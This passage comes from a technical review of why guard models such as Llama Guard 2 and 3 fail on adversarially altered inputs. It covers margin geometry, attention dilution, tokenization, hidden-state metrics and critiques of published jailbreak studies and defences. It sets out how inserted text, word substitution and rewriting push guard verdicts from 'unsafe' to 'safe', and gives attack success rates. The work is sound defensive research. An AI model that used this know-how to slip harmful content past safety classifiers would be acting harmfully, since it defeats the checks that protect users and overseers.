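where θ is the angle between the shift and the read-out vector. An "unsafe" verdict becomes "safe" when cos θ is below −m/‖s‖. With a margin of 2 and a shift of length 10, the cosine has to be below −0.2. For a read-out vector of another length, we first divide the margin by that length.

In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one. The cosine between them has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, so a cosine of −0.2 is almost 13 standard deviations from zero. A random shift of length 10 would typically change the margin by only 0.16, and it would typically take a length of 128 to change the margin by 2. If modest shifts often flip verdicts, they can't point in random directions.

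There are good reasons to expect that they don't. For the prompt that Islam and colleagues examined, the gain from embedding to final state ranged from about 615 in the most sensitive direction to 0.000000003 in the least sensitive. Two embedding changes of equal length can therefore have completely different effects. Fernando and Guitchounts summarise this concentration with a measure called effective rank. They multiply the Jacobians of all the layers, find the gain σ_i for each of the product's principal directions, and compute

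exp(−Σ p_i log p_i), with p_i = σ_i² / Σ σ_j²

If seven directions had equal gains and the rest had none, the result would be 7. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 6.7 out of a possible 4,096. In OLMo 3 7B, it fell from about 326 before training to 42 afterwards, so training produces much of this concentration. A random embedding change of length 10 would have a component of only about 0.4 within any given set of seven directions.

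An attacker who searches for effective wordings could find changes that lie mostly in the sensitive directions, while an ordinary paraphrase might do so only by chance. These measurements can't show whether that happens in a guard model, because Fernando and Guitchounts used general text and a model without guard training. Their matrices also follow a single position, so they leave out what attention carries between positions. The effective rank describes only the relative sizes of the gains, so a direction outside the leading seven may still have enough gain to change a margin that is close to zero.

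When the margin between a model's two leading tokens is very close to zero, rounding errors are enough to change which one leads. Islam and colleagues adjusted an input until Llama 3.1 8B gave its two leading tokens almost equal scores. They then varied the embedding over a grid in steps of a ten-billionth, and the leading token differed between about 16% of neighbouring grid points. So if a guard's verdict flips after a change of wording when its margin is practically zero, the flip is weak evidence that the wording mattered.

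### How added tokens dilute attention

Inserted text can take attention weight away from the decisive words, an effect known as attention dilution. Suppose the token that reveals the harm has an attention score of 4 at the last position, and 50 other tokens score 0. The softmax gives the decisive token a weight of

e⁴ / (e⁴ + 50) = 54.6 / 104.6 = 0.52

Adding 20 tokens that also score 0 lowers this weight to 54.6 / 124.6 = 0.44. If the 20 new tokens score 2 instead, each adds e² = 7.4 to the sum and the weight falls to 0.22. A single new token that scores 5 would have about the same effect, since e⁵ and 20 × 7.4 are both about 148. The scores of the added tokens can therefore matter much more than their number.

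In the case with the score of 2, the decisive token's value vector contributes about 41% as much as before to the output of this attention operation. The added tokens' value vectors receive the weight it lost, and they may point towards "safe", towards "unsafe" or in an unrelated direction. The decisive token's score would have to rise from 4 to about 5.4 to restore its original weight of 0.52. Other attention operations in the same or later layers may still give the decisive token a high weight.

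Word substitution can change the weight by changing the score itself. If a replacement word scores 3 instead of 4 among the original 50 tokens, its weight falls to 20.1 / 70.1 = 0.29, a larger drop than adding 20 tokens with a score of 0 causes. A weight w changes with its own score at the rate w(1 − w), which is greatest when w is 0.5. A weight of 0.52 is therefore near maximum sensitivity, while a weight of 0.95 would fall little with the same change in score.

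### From fragments to words

A tokenizer usually gives a common word a single token and splits a rarer one into fragments. The split can depend on spelling, capital letters or a preceding space. For example, a tokenizer might split "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness" in one text and into "unh", "appi" and "ness" in another. The two versions have no token in common, and the embedding of "appi" contains little information about the whole word's meaning.

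The early layers have to combine the word's fragments. Attention carries information about the earlier fragments to the position of the last one, the first position that can draw on all of them. The feed-forward network there can then add components that training has linked to this combination. According to *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026), research on language models has generally found surface features such as word form in the early layers and more abstract meaning in later ones.

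Splitting a word into different tokens changes the embeddings and the number of positions, even when a reader sees the same word. If the early layers have learned to combine both sets of tokens, the hidden states at the word's last token should become similar after a few layers. An unusual split may have been rare in the training data, so the layers may form only a partial representation of the word, or form it later, with fewer layers left to combine it with the rest of the request. Both cases start with a large difference at layer 0, so a researcher has to compare the last token's hidden states over the following layers to tell them apart.

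### Measures of distance and angle

The simplest measure of the shift is relative distance, its length divided by the length of the clean hidden state:

r(l) = ‖h′(l) − h(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖

where h′(l) is the attacked state. Dividing by ‖h(l)‖ corrects for the growth of the state, but the result contains no information about direction. A shift straight along the read-out vector and one perpendicular to it can have the same relative distance. The number also needs a control, because harmless rewording moves the states too. To link a large r to wrong verdicts, a study has to compare it with r for changes of similar extent that leave the verdict correct.

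When the two texts have different numbers of tokens, researchers usually compare last-token states or averages over all positions. Averaging creates another problem because a suffix adds new positions, which changes the average even though the request's own states stay the same.

Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two states:

cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

The cosine similarity of two hidden states is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Its main weakness is that hidden states tend to share a large component. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that the states of randomly chosen tokens tend to point in similar directions, and that a few coordinates can have unusually large values. Suppose that two states share a component of length 10, and that each also has a perpendicular component of length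 1 that encodes harm, with opposite signs. Their cosine is (100 − 1) / (100 + 1) = 0.98, even though their harm components are opposite. Subtracting the shared component first would give −1. Because a cosine of 0.98 has no fixed meaning, a study should also report the value for unrelated texts at the same layer.

### Measures that use labelled texts

If researchers have texts with known labels, they can look for a harm direction, along which harmful and harmless inputs differ. The simplest choice is the difference between the two class averages at a layer:

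v = (μ_harm − μ_safe) / ‖μ_harm − μ_safe‖

The projection v · h then gives the position of a hidden state along this direction. If an attack lowers the projection, the attacked text has moved towards the harmless ones. Mohammad and Bayazıt use linear discriminant analysis instead, which multiplies the difference of the averages by the inverse of a matrix S_W:

v ∝ S_W⁻¹ (μ_harm − μ_safe)

S_W describes how much texts with the same label vary. Its inverse gives less weight to directions in which they vary a lot, such as length or style.

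A harm direction depends on the texts used to find it. If the harmful examples are mostly commands and the harmless ones mostly questions, the direction will partly separate commands from questions. Mohammad and Bayazıt obtained nearly the same directions from five random splits of their data, with cosines above 0.97, but all the splits would share any such bias. The direction also depends on the method used to find it. Sim and Park's *Geometry-Lite* (2026) found that boundaries fitted to the labels separated familiar data more sharply, while class averages held up better on the hardest benchmarks left out of training. Even a good harm direction may differ from the read-out vector. If the cosine between them is 0.3, a shift of length 5 against the harm direction lowers the margin by only 1.5, again with a read-out vector of length 1.

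A class-separation score describes two whole groups of texts. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, use the Fisher score

FS = ‖μ_harm − μ_safe‖ / (σ_harm + σ_safe + ε)

where each σ is the average spread within a class and ε prevents division by zero. The spread adds up over all dimensions, although only the spread along the line between the averages affects how well that line separates the classes. Suppose the averages are 4 units apart and each class has a standard deviation of 1 in each of 100 dimensions. The spread in each class is then about 10 and the score about 0.2, which looks poor. Yet a boundary halfway between the averages would label about 98% of texts correctly if their values follow a normal distribution.

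The Fisher score can also improve while a guard's behaviour gets worse. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned WildGuard on ordinary harmless instructions, its score rose from 0.97 to 1.01, but its refusals of harmful prompts fell from 35% to 5%, or from seven to one. They tested only 20 prompts and counted refusals by keyword instead of using the guard's normal verdicts, but the result still illustrates that separate groups of hidden states do not guarantee correct outputs.

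### Comparing and mapping sets of states

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two sets of hidden states for the same list of texts. These might be the clean and attacked versions of 500 prompts, or the states at two layers. We subtract the average from each set and put the results in matrices X and Y with one row per text. The linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA compares the pattern of similarities among the texts in one set with the pattern in the other, and it equals 1 when the patterns are identical except for an overall scale. It does not change if all the states in one set rotate together.

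CKA is useful for comparing models with different internal coordinates, but it can miss the change that flips a verdict. It subtracts the average state from each set, so if an attack moves every last-token state by the same vector, the score stays at 1. Yet a common shift of 3 units against a unit read-out vector would flip every "unsafe" verdict with a margin below 3. Small samples can also inflate the score. For two unrelated sets of 64 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives about 0.98. The bias is probably smaller for real hidden states, which vary in fewer directions.

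Researchers often show hidden states on a flat map. Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the perpendicular directions along which the states vary most, and the map uses the first two:

z = Wᵀ(h − h̄)

The columns of W are these two directions and h̄ is the average state. PCA selects directions by their variance, whether or not they affect the verdict. If the states have variances of 50 and 30 along two directions and 0.5 along the read-out vector, the map accounts for over 99% of the variance but leaves out the margin. Harmful and harmless texts may therefore overlap on the map even when a simple boundary separates them in the full space. Conversely, clean and attacked texts may form separate clusters only because the attacked ones are longer. Other methods, such as t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep neighbouring points together but can distort the distances between clusters, so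 a wide gap on such a map is poor evidence of a large shift.

### Decoding the layers and tracing attention

Layer-wise decoding, also known as the logit lens, applies the model's output step to an intermediate layer. For a guard model it gives a provisional margin at every layer:

m(l) = w · Norm(h_last(l))

where w is the read-out vector and Norm the model's final normalisation. If the clean and attacked inputs have similar provisional margins up to layer 20 and then diverge, the later layers are an obvious place to look for the cause. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) cites earlier work in which this kind of decoding showed predictions taking shape gradually over the layers.

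However, training fits the output step to the final layer. An intermediate state may contain the necessary information along other directions, which later layers convert into the form that the output step uses. So a provisional verdict of "safe" at layer 5 doesn't mean that the model has classified the text as safe. In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), a related decoding method gave unintelligible results for the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B and two other models. This is a particular problem for a theory about the embedding layer, because the method is least reliable in the early layers, which matter most to such a theory. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, first multiplies the intermediate state by an average Jacobian to approximate the effect of the remaining layers. This may be a poor approximation for an attacked input, whose own Jacobian can be quite different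 from the average.

The direct way to look for dilution is to compare attention weights before and after a change, but these weights only partly determine what each token contributes. A token's contribution is its value vector multiplied by its weight, so a token with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 1 contributes a vector of length 0.6, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 10 contributes one of length 2. Yudin and colleagues also describe attention sinks, a few tokens that often receive a large share of the weight but add little information. After the first layer, a position's hidden state already contains information from earlier positions, so the last position can receive the harmful content through a token in the closing instructions while giving almost no weight to the harmful words themselves.

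## What has been seen inside Llama Guard

According to Lv and colleagues, Llama Guard fails because an adversarial change shifts the input's representation in the embedding layer, the following layers amplify the shift, and attention in the last layers spreads away from the words that reveal the harm. They use accuracy figures to establish how often the guard fails, but their explanation depends on plots of its internal states.

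### How often the guard fails

The texts came from BeaverTails and two other public benchmarks, AdvBench and XSTest. AdvBench contains direct harmful instructions, and XSTest checks for exaggerated safety, the tendency to treat harmless prompts as dangerous. No public dataset of attacks on guard models existed, so Lv and colleagues reproduced 12 published methods of changing a text. Two insert text, seven replace words and three rewrite sentences. The paper reports 100 examples for each method on each dataset.

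The table shows the unmodified guards' robust accuracy, the percentage of attacked inputs they classify correctly. Each figure is our average of the paper's separate scores for each method.

| Guard | Dataset | Inserted text | Word substitution | Sentence rewriting | All 12 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | BeaverTails | 16.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | XSTest | 12.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
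| Llama Guard 3 | AdvBench | 26.0 | 30.6 | 0.0 | 22.2 |
| Llama Guard 2 | BeaverTails | 28.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama Guard 2 | XSTest | 18.0 | 18.6 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | AdvBench | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Lv and colleagues give an upper limit for these accuracies of 3% in the text of their paper and 5% in the abstract, but some scores are higher than both. The 3% limit is right for Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails and XSTest, but its scores on AdvBench average 22.2%. Llama Guard 2 scores above 3% on BeaverTails and XSTest. Across all 36 combinations of method and dataset, Llama Guard 3 averages 9.0% and Llama Guard 2 averages 7.0%. Both guards therefore still misclassify more than nine in ten attacked texts on average, so the main finding holds.

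AdvBench is the easiest dataset for Llama Guard 3 and the hardest for Llama Guard 2, although the two models have the same size and number of layers. The paper does not discuss this difference, which could come from the guards' training or from how the attacks were run. Some scores may also be based on fewer texts than reported. All seven word-substitution scores for Llama Guard 2 on XSTest are multiples of 5, which would be a rare coincidence with 100 texts per score but is unavoidable with 20.

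A score of 0% is remarkable because a guard that guessed at random would be right about half the time, and one that labelled everything safe would still be right on every harmless text. BeaverTails and XSTest both include harmless texts, so either Lv and colleagues attacked only harmful ones, or the attacks also made the guard label harmless texts "unsafe". They do not report the mix of harmful and harmless texts. This matters because attention drifting away from harmful words could explain why a guard passes a harmful text, but not why it blocks a harmless one.

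### Where the labels came from

To decide which verdicts were correct, Lv and colleagues combined the judgements of Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation endpoint (an online classifier) and human checkers. They considered a label credible if all three agreed. Llama Guard 3 therefore could not be wrong on a clean text, and its 100% clean accuracy on every dataset results from how the texts were selected. Llama Guard 2 was not used for labelling but also scored 100% on all three datasets, which suggests that the rule kept mostly easy texts. By contrast, Llama Guard 3 caught only 21.8% of Young's harmful prompts.

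If anything, a guard should be harder to fool on texts that it classifies easily, so the selection doesn't make the attacks look stronger than they are. But the drop from 100% to 2% can't be used to estimate how much an attack would lower the guard's performance on ordinary traffic, where it makes mistakes even without an attack.

The paper cannot have applied the same rule to the attacked texts, since Llama Guard 3 would then have scored 100% on those too. Each attacked text presumably kept the label of its clean version. The paper reports no separate check that the meaning survived, so if a rewrite removed the harm, a correct verdict of "safe" would count as an error. This risk is greatest with sentence rewriting, where Llama Guard 3 scored 0% on all three datasets.

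Robust accuracy also depends heavily on which model the attacker targets. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports tests on 50 harmful prompts with inserted text. Llama Guard 3 caught all 50 when the attack targeted only the chat model, but one when the attack used the same budget to lower the guard's harm score as well. WildGuard's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 22%. Lv and colleagues don't say which model they attacked, but their near-zero scores suggest that it was the guard.

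Other guard models share this weakness. *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested 15 guard models and found that a single adversarial token caused a misclassification 44.5% of the time on average.

### Hidden states at the first and last layers

Lv and colleagues first looked inside Llama Guard by running clean and attacked XSTest texts through it and plotting the internal representations along their first three principal components. The attacked points are already separate from the clean ones at layer 0, and the gap is wider at layer 32. Lv and colleagues conclude that the shift begins in the embeddings and grows with depth. The captions name the model only as Llama Guard, which could mean either version, since both have 32 layers.

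A wider gap in the second plot is weak evidence of amplification. Hidden states become longer with depth, so the gap can widen on the plot while shrinking relative to their length. The paper gives no distances that would settle this, and it does not report how much of the variance the three components cover. It is also unclear whether the second plot shows hidden states at all, because the text describes layer 32 as "output logits", which are different.

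A larger problem is that the paper does not define what each point in its plots represents. The points cannot be last-token states, because the template's last token is fixed and would show no shift at layer 0. They could be averages over the whole text or states at some other position. They could even be separate tokens from one text, since the appendix describes each of its plots as showing a different sample.

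Averaging makes a shift at layer 0 inevitable. If a clean text has n tokens with average embedding μ, and the attack adds k tokens with average embedding ν, the average moves by

k / (n + k) × (ν − μ)

If a request has 30 tokens and the attack adds 20, the attacked point lies 40% of the way from the request's average embedding to that of the added text. If the average also includes 300 template tokens, the figure drops to under 6%. The formula does not depend on whether the added text fools the guard, so 20 harmless tokens with the same average embedding would move the point by the same amount.

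The other choices have the same problem. If each point is one token, the tokens that both texts share coincide at layer 0 and the changed ones do not. If each point is the last token of the request, before the closing template, an added suffix replaces it with an unrelated token, and the plot shows the distance between two words. Unless each point is the fixed last token, the attacked points must be displaced at layer 0, whatever causes the wrong verdict.

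PCA can make such a displacement easier to see. If an attack adds similar text to many requests, their averages move in a similar direction, and with enough attacked points this shared movement may become one of the three plotted components.

### Verdicts decoded at each layer

The second observation is about where in the model the verdicts for clean and attacked inputs diverge. Lv and colleagues applied the model's output step to every layer and converted the results into probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". They describe the probability curves for clean and attacked inputs as indistinguishable through layer 27. In the last five layers the curves separate sharply, and the attacked input ends with the wrong verdict.

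The appendix shows more pairs of original and successfully attacked inputs. A successful attack changes the verdict by definition, so the curves must have separated by layer 32, and the informative part is the layer where they start to separate. Because the paper presents individual examples without an average curve or a measure of spread, a reader cannot tell how typical layer 27 is.

The curves may look flat before that layer only because of how they are plotted. Suppose that at layer 20 of the clean input, "unsafe" scores 15 points below the leading token and "safe" 17 points below, and that the attack swaps these two scores. The provisional margin then goes from 2 to −2. But a token 15 points below the leader has a probability of at most e⁻¹⁵, or about 0.0000003, so on an axis from 0 to 1 all the curves would lie on the bottom line. They would begin to separate only when later layers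 raised the scores of the two label words relative to the rest of the vocabulary. This problem disappears if the probabilities compare only "safe" and "unsafe" with each other, but the paper does not specify which calculation it used.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, had a related problem when they read verdicts from the scores of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. One guard outputs two line breaks before its verdict. The label words had almost no probability at the position the researchers first checked, so a guard that blocks nearly everything appeared to block nothing. They now report the total probability of the two labels with every run and treat a value well below 1 as a measurement error. Reporting this total for each layer would show whether Lv and colleagues' early curves contain any information.

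Other evidence suggests that Llama Guard distinguishes harmful from harmless text long before layer 27. In *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024) trained a simple linear classifier on hidden states from different layers of Llama Guard 3 8B. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.95 at layer 9, 0.96 at layer 12 and 0.94 at layer 32. The guard's own verdicts scored 0.71 on the same texts.

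Those scores probably overstate how much the guard represents about harm. All the unsafe texts came from one dataset and all the safe ones from another, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, so the classifier could have relied partly on style. Sawtell and colleagues also left out texts modified to get past filters. Still, layer 9 contains some information that separates the two groups. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) similarly found that harm was easiest to read at layer 22 of 36 in the general model Qwen3-4B, and attributes this to later layers converting meaning back into words.

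### Attention maps

For their third observation, Lv and colleagues used heat maps to show how much attention the output gives to each input token at each layer. On a clean text, a few key tokens receive much of the weight. On the attacked version, the weight is more spread out, and they infer that the guard misclassifies the text because it loses the decisive cues.

Some of this fading is unavoidable when an attack inserts text, since the added tokens take part of the weight. A fairer comparison uses only tokens that appear in both versions. The softmax gives two tokens with scores s_i and s_j weights in the ratio

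a_i / a_j = e^(s_i − s_j)

Adding other tokens does not change the ratio between two words' weights as long as their scores stay the same. If the decisive word has eight times the weight of a neutral word both before and after the attack, the added text has only reduced both words' share of the total. If the ratio falls from eight to two, the scores themselves have changed. The maps show colours, without giving the ratios. Added tokens cannot explain a more diffuse map for word substitutions that keep the length constant, but the paper does not separate the maps by class of attack.

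The paper also doesn't explain how it combines the several attention operations in each layer into one map. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), a study of chat models, averages the maps over these operations and over all prompts of a class, which reduces the influence of single examples, but it still warns that attention alone does not encode meaning. Diffuse attention could also result from the failure. If earlier layers have already lost the evidence of harm at the key tokens, later layers are less likely to give those tokens a high weight.

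### How an early shift can fit a late change of verdict

According to the paper's introduction, about 20 layers amplify noise in the embeddings, but the decoded probabilities show no difference for 27 layers. The timing seems inconsistent, but both can be true if the early difference lies in directions that do not affect the decoded probabilities.

Suppose each hidden state contains a number x for the evidence of harm, which the output step cannot read, and a number y, which is the provisional margin. For both the clean and the attacked input, y stays at 0 through layer 27. In one possible model, x is 2 for the clean input and −1 for the attacked one from an early layer onwards, and each of the last five layers adds 0.4x to y. The final margins are

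clean: 5 × 0.4 × 2 = 4

attacked: 5 × 0.4 × (−1) = −2

In a second possible model, x is 2 for both inputs at every layer, so the attack doesn't remove the evidence of harm. But some other feature of the attacked input, such as its unusual tokens, changes the update in each of the last five layers from 0.4x to −0.2x. The final margins are again 4 and −2, since 5 × (−0.2) × 2 = −2. Layer-wise decoding gives the same curves for both models, which show nothing until layer 27 and then separate rapidly.

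The two models differ in where the fault lies in the network. If x changes early, the last layers work correctly but receive a state that already misrepresents the request, so retraining them alone would probably achieve little. If x survives, the last layers misuse correct evidence, and retraining them might be enough. An early repair could help in both cases, because it could also remove the unusual feature before the last layers respond to it.

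Lv and colleagues argue that most of the distortion arises after the model has finished extracting general features, so the most efficient defence is to intervene before layer 27, ideally at the embedding layer. They therefore built Gamma-Guard with small trainable modules after the embeddings and in some of the later layers. Their conclusion does not follow from the curves, which are equally compatible with a fault in layers 28 to 32. The paper does not report testing a probe trained on clean texts, which could help settle the question. If such a probe still classified attacked texts as harmful at layer 20, evidence of the harm would have survived at least to that layer.

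### Testing the embedding-layer explanation

Anyone who claims that the embedding layer causes the failure has to explain why some changes to the embeddings flip the verdict and others of the same size do not. Lv and colleagues report no control with harmless edits, such as replacing equally many words without changing the verdict. If harmless edits moved the states as far at layer 0 as the edits that flip the verdict, and the two groups began to differ only at layer 15, the failure would originate in the layers between.

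The failed attacks could have served as a control without any new texts. By the paper's figures, Llama Guard 3 still gave the right verdict on 266 of 1,200 attacked AdvBench texts. These texts were altered by the same methods as the successful attacks, and many probably contain a similar number of changed words. Comparing the shifts in the two groups layer by layer would show whether the shift at layer 0 is related to the outcome.

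Accuracy scores offer a rougher test of whether changes to the request's embeddings cause the failure. If they do, accuracy should be highest for inserted text, which leaves those embeddings unchanged, and lowest for rewriting, which changes most of them. Llama Guard 3's scores on BeaverTails follow this order, with 16% for inserted text, 0.3% for word substitution and 0% for rewriting. On AdvBench, however, it scored slightly higher on word substitution (30.6%) than on inserted text (26%), and Llama Guard 2's scores follow no consistent order. Even a perfect order would be weak evidence, because the methods also differ in how thoroughly they search for wording that gets past the guard.

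Lv and colleagues describe the change as noise, and their analysis of the repair assumes that the perturbation ε is much smaller than the embedding x. This is often false for a replaced token, because two perpendicular embeddings of equal length are 1.41 times that length apart. Inserted text does not perturb any existing embedding. They also call the noise "high-frequency", meaning that it varies quickly from one position to the next, but they do not report measuring its frequencies.

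Distances would have made the claim easier to test, though the size of a shift does not reliably predict behaviour. In their fine-tuning tests, Hossain and colleagues also measured how far the last-token states moved along 32 directions chosen mainly to separate harmful from harmless prompts. WildGuard's states moved by 17.2 on average, and its refusals fell sharply. Llama Guard 3's states moved by 46.0, but its refusals of the same 20 prompts rose from one to three. State vectors differ in length between models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

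### Evidence from other guards

No one appears to have repeated the three observations on another family of guard models, or compared them between Llama Guard 2 and 3. Most studies that include several guards test only the guards' output labels. Mohammad and Bayazıt, for example, tracked harmfulness through the layers of general language models but used Llama Guard 3 and three other guards only as baselines.

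Zhang and colleagues come closest to following up on the Gamma-Guard analysis, which they describe as qualitative, but they ask a different question. They test whether Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard still represent harmful content when it is encoded, for instance with a cipher or invisible characters. They trained a probe on the hidden states for 100 harmful and 100 harmless plain texts with matching topics, then applied it to encoded versions under 19 conditions. For a few of these encodings, the probe could still detect the harmful content in both guards.

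Most of their first results turned out to be false. A standard significance test suggested that the probe could read harmful content under 17 of the 19 conditions in Llama Guard 3 and 12 in WildGuard. But the harmful prompts differed in length from the harmless ones, and encoding preserved that difference. After the researchers allowed for length, 6 conditions remained for Llama Guard 3 and 7 for WildGuard. They then required the probe to do clearly better than it did on encodings that the guard's base model cannot decode, which left 4 conditions for each guard.

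The rejected results included the study's most striking one, in which Llama Guard 3 appeared to represent the harmful content of 77% of the prompts in one cipher while blocking none of them. Its base model could not decode that cipher, so the probe had apparently picked up surface features of the text. Clean and attacked texts in the Gamma-Guard plots can also differ in length and in unusual tokens, and Lv and colleagues report no control for either.

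Zhang and colleagues also found that their probe worked partly by recognising individual prompts. Its training data included the plain version of each text, so it could score the encoded version correctly without detecting any harm. When they tested it only on prompts absent from its training data, the finding no longer held in one more condition for Llama Guard 3. The best result fell from 0.985 to 0.845, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

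## What larger studies of chat models show about the layers

Researchers have examined the hidden states of chat models in far more detail than those of guard models. Their results are relevant to guards because chat and guard models often share a base model. Meta built Llama Guard 3 8B from Llama 3.1 8B, and the guard MD-Judge is a fine-tuned Mistral 7B. A few hundred steps of safety training probably leave much of how the base model combines words unchanged.

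The evidence is still indirect, because a guard model produces a label, while a chat model begins an answer. A chat model also learns to follow instructions, so it may comply with a request even when its hidden states represent the request as harmful. Many attacks on chat models work by making a compliant opening more likely, but a guard's verdict has no such opening. A guard's template also usually ends with a question or instruction about safety, which a chat model never receives, so the last-token states of the two models serve different purposes. Studies of chat models can show how an attack may spread through a similar network, but not at which layer a guard fails.

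### From a hundred prompts to thirty thousand

The largest of these studies, *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025), ran 32,507 prompts through Vicuna-7B, a 32-layer chat model fine-tuned from Llama. The set contained 20,000 harmless prompts, 8,556 harmful prompts that failed to get a harmful answer, and 3,951 attack prompts that got one. Seven methods produced the attack prompts, some by inserting text and others by rewriting or reframing the request. One method supplied 1,872 of them and another only 110. All the attack prompts started from AdvBench requests, whereas the plain harmful prompts also came from other collections.

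Gao and colleagues recorded the last-token state at each layer and mapped the states onto a plane with multidimensional scaling, which preserves the distances between them as closely as possible. On these maps, the plain harmful prompts form a cluster, and the researchers call its edge the safety boundary. Most attacked prompts lie outside this boundary from the first layers onwards. The displacement is largest in the early and middle layers. In the late layers, the attacked prompts gather together and partly overlap the harmful cluster.

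They also measured this in the full space. At each layer they drew a ball around the centre of the harmful states, just large enough to hold 80% of them, and fewer than 40% of the attacked states fell inside. This is better evidence than a map because it involves no projection. However, it measures only distance from the centre, so an attacked state outside the ball may have moved towards the harmless prompts or in an unrelated direction.

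The early shift resembles the one Lv and colleagues reported for Llama Guard but doesn't confirm their explanation. Gao and colleagues number the transformer layers from 0 to 31, so their layer 0 is the first transformer layer, after attention has combined the words. They did not examine the embedding layer.

Gao and colleagues also repeated earlier analyses with more prompts. *JailbreakLens*, a 2024 study, had used 100 prompts of each kind. With that number, a straight line on a map of the first layer separated harmful from harmless prompts, and most attacked prompts fell on the harmless side. With 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts, the line no longer separated the two groups, and about half of the attacked prompts lay with the harmful ones. In a second case, the attacked prompts lay close to the harmless ones at layer 27 when there were 60 prompts of each kind, but apart from both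 groups when there were 500. In a third, the attacked prompts at layer 14 moved from between the two groups to the harmful side when the sample grew from 60 to 500.

These reversals are a good reason to distrust claims based on plots of only a few prompts, including the Llama Guard plots. They don't prove that the number of prompts caused the change, because a larger sample can also include more varied sources, and PCA and t-SNE compute a new map whenever the data change. Drawing many samples of 100 prompts from the same pool would show how much the plots vary by chance.

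Gao and colleagues conclude from their two-dimensional maps that harmful and harmless prompts overlap at most layers and that no flat boundary separates them. That may be true only of the maps, since groups that overlap in two dimensions can still be separable in the full 4,096. But a flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions can separate any 4,097 points in general position, whatever their labels, so perfect separation of a few hundred prompts is meaningful only if the boundary also works on new ones.

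### Moving the state at random

To test whether the boundary affects behaviour, Gao and colleagues pushed the states of harmful prompts in random directions. At one layer they replaced the state h with

h + r u

where u is a random direction of length 1 and r is the distance. They then counted how often the model still refused. With no shift it refused more than 99% of the prompts. At their layer 0, refusals fell sharply at distances between 10 and 20, and more gradually elsewhere. The distance at which refusals fell fastest increased with depth, which they interpret as a boundary that widens from layer to layer.

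A simpler explanation for the widening is that hidden states usually get longer with depth, so a shift of a given length turns a later state by a smaller angle. The critical distance would then increase even if every layer were equally sensitive to a change of angle. Dividing each distance by the length of the hidden state at that layer would distinguish the two explanations.

A random shift also simulates an attack poorly, because it barely moves the model's internal state along any particular direction, such as one that encodes harm. If refusals drop sharply anyway, the shift has probably disrupted the whole computation.

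Such damage is hard to recognise because the scoring counts a response as a refusal only if it contains a stock phrase such as an apology. In the one example that Gao and colleagues print, the model refused at a distance of 5 and complied at 30. At 80 its answer began mid-sentence but still declined, and at 100 it started to write a slide presentation. The result changed three times, whereas a single boundary would produce only one change. Applying the same shifts to harmless questions would show whether the model could still answer sensibly.

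### A defence that limits extreme values

Gao and colleagues used the idea of a boundary to build a defence. It changes single coordinates of the hidden state while the model runs, according to

x′ = μ + α tanh(β(x − μ))

Here x is one coordinate and μ is the average coordinate at that layer, estimated from 400 harmful prompts. The function tanh is nearly linear around zero and levels off at ±1, so no coordinate can end up further than α from the average. With μ = 0, α = 2 and β = 0.5, a coordinate of 0.2 becomes 0.199, while a coordinate of 4 becomes 1.93. The defence leaves coordinates near the average almost unchanged only if α times β equals 1.

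An automatic search chose the settings and the layers. It looked for the highest value of

0.8 × (share of attacks refused) + 0.2 × (share of layers left unchanged)

The search mainly selected layers 5 and 12 for Vicuna-7B, layers 2 and 12 for Llama 2, and similar early and middle layers for two other models. Gao and colleagues take this as confirmation that these layers matter most. But they started the search with the defence switched on at layers 2 and 12, the same layers it selected for Llama 2. Starting the search from late or random layers would be a fairer test.

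The table shows the results on the full AdvBench set, as the percentage of prompts refused.

| Type of attack | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.7 | 99.8 |
| Suffix made for each request | 5.3 | 98.2 |
| One suffix for all requests | 87.5 | 99.7 |
| Fluent suffix | 59.9 | 98.0 |
| Prompt generated by a trained model | 82.1 | 97.7 |
| Prompt refined by a second language model | 28.2 | 91.5 |
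| Readable text built around the request | 2.5 | 20.8 |

The abstract claims an average of over 98%, but the average in this table is 86.5%, even when unattacked prompts are included. The claim does fit Llama 2 in a smaller test of 50 requests, where the defended model refused 98% of attacked prompts on average. But Llama 2 is a more cautious model and refused 98% of the prompts with readable framing even without the defence. Vicuna-7B refused 44% of those prompts in the smaller test with the defence.

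The defence adds about half a percent to Vicuna-7B's running time and barely changed the average quality of its answers, which went from 3.28 to 3.33 on a five-point scale. A competing defence, which first has the model analyse the user's intention, stopped every attack in the smaller test but nearly doubled the running time and lowered the quality score to 2.69.

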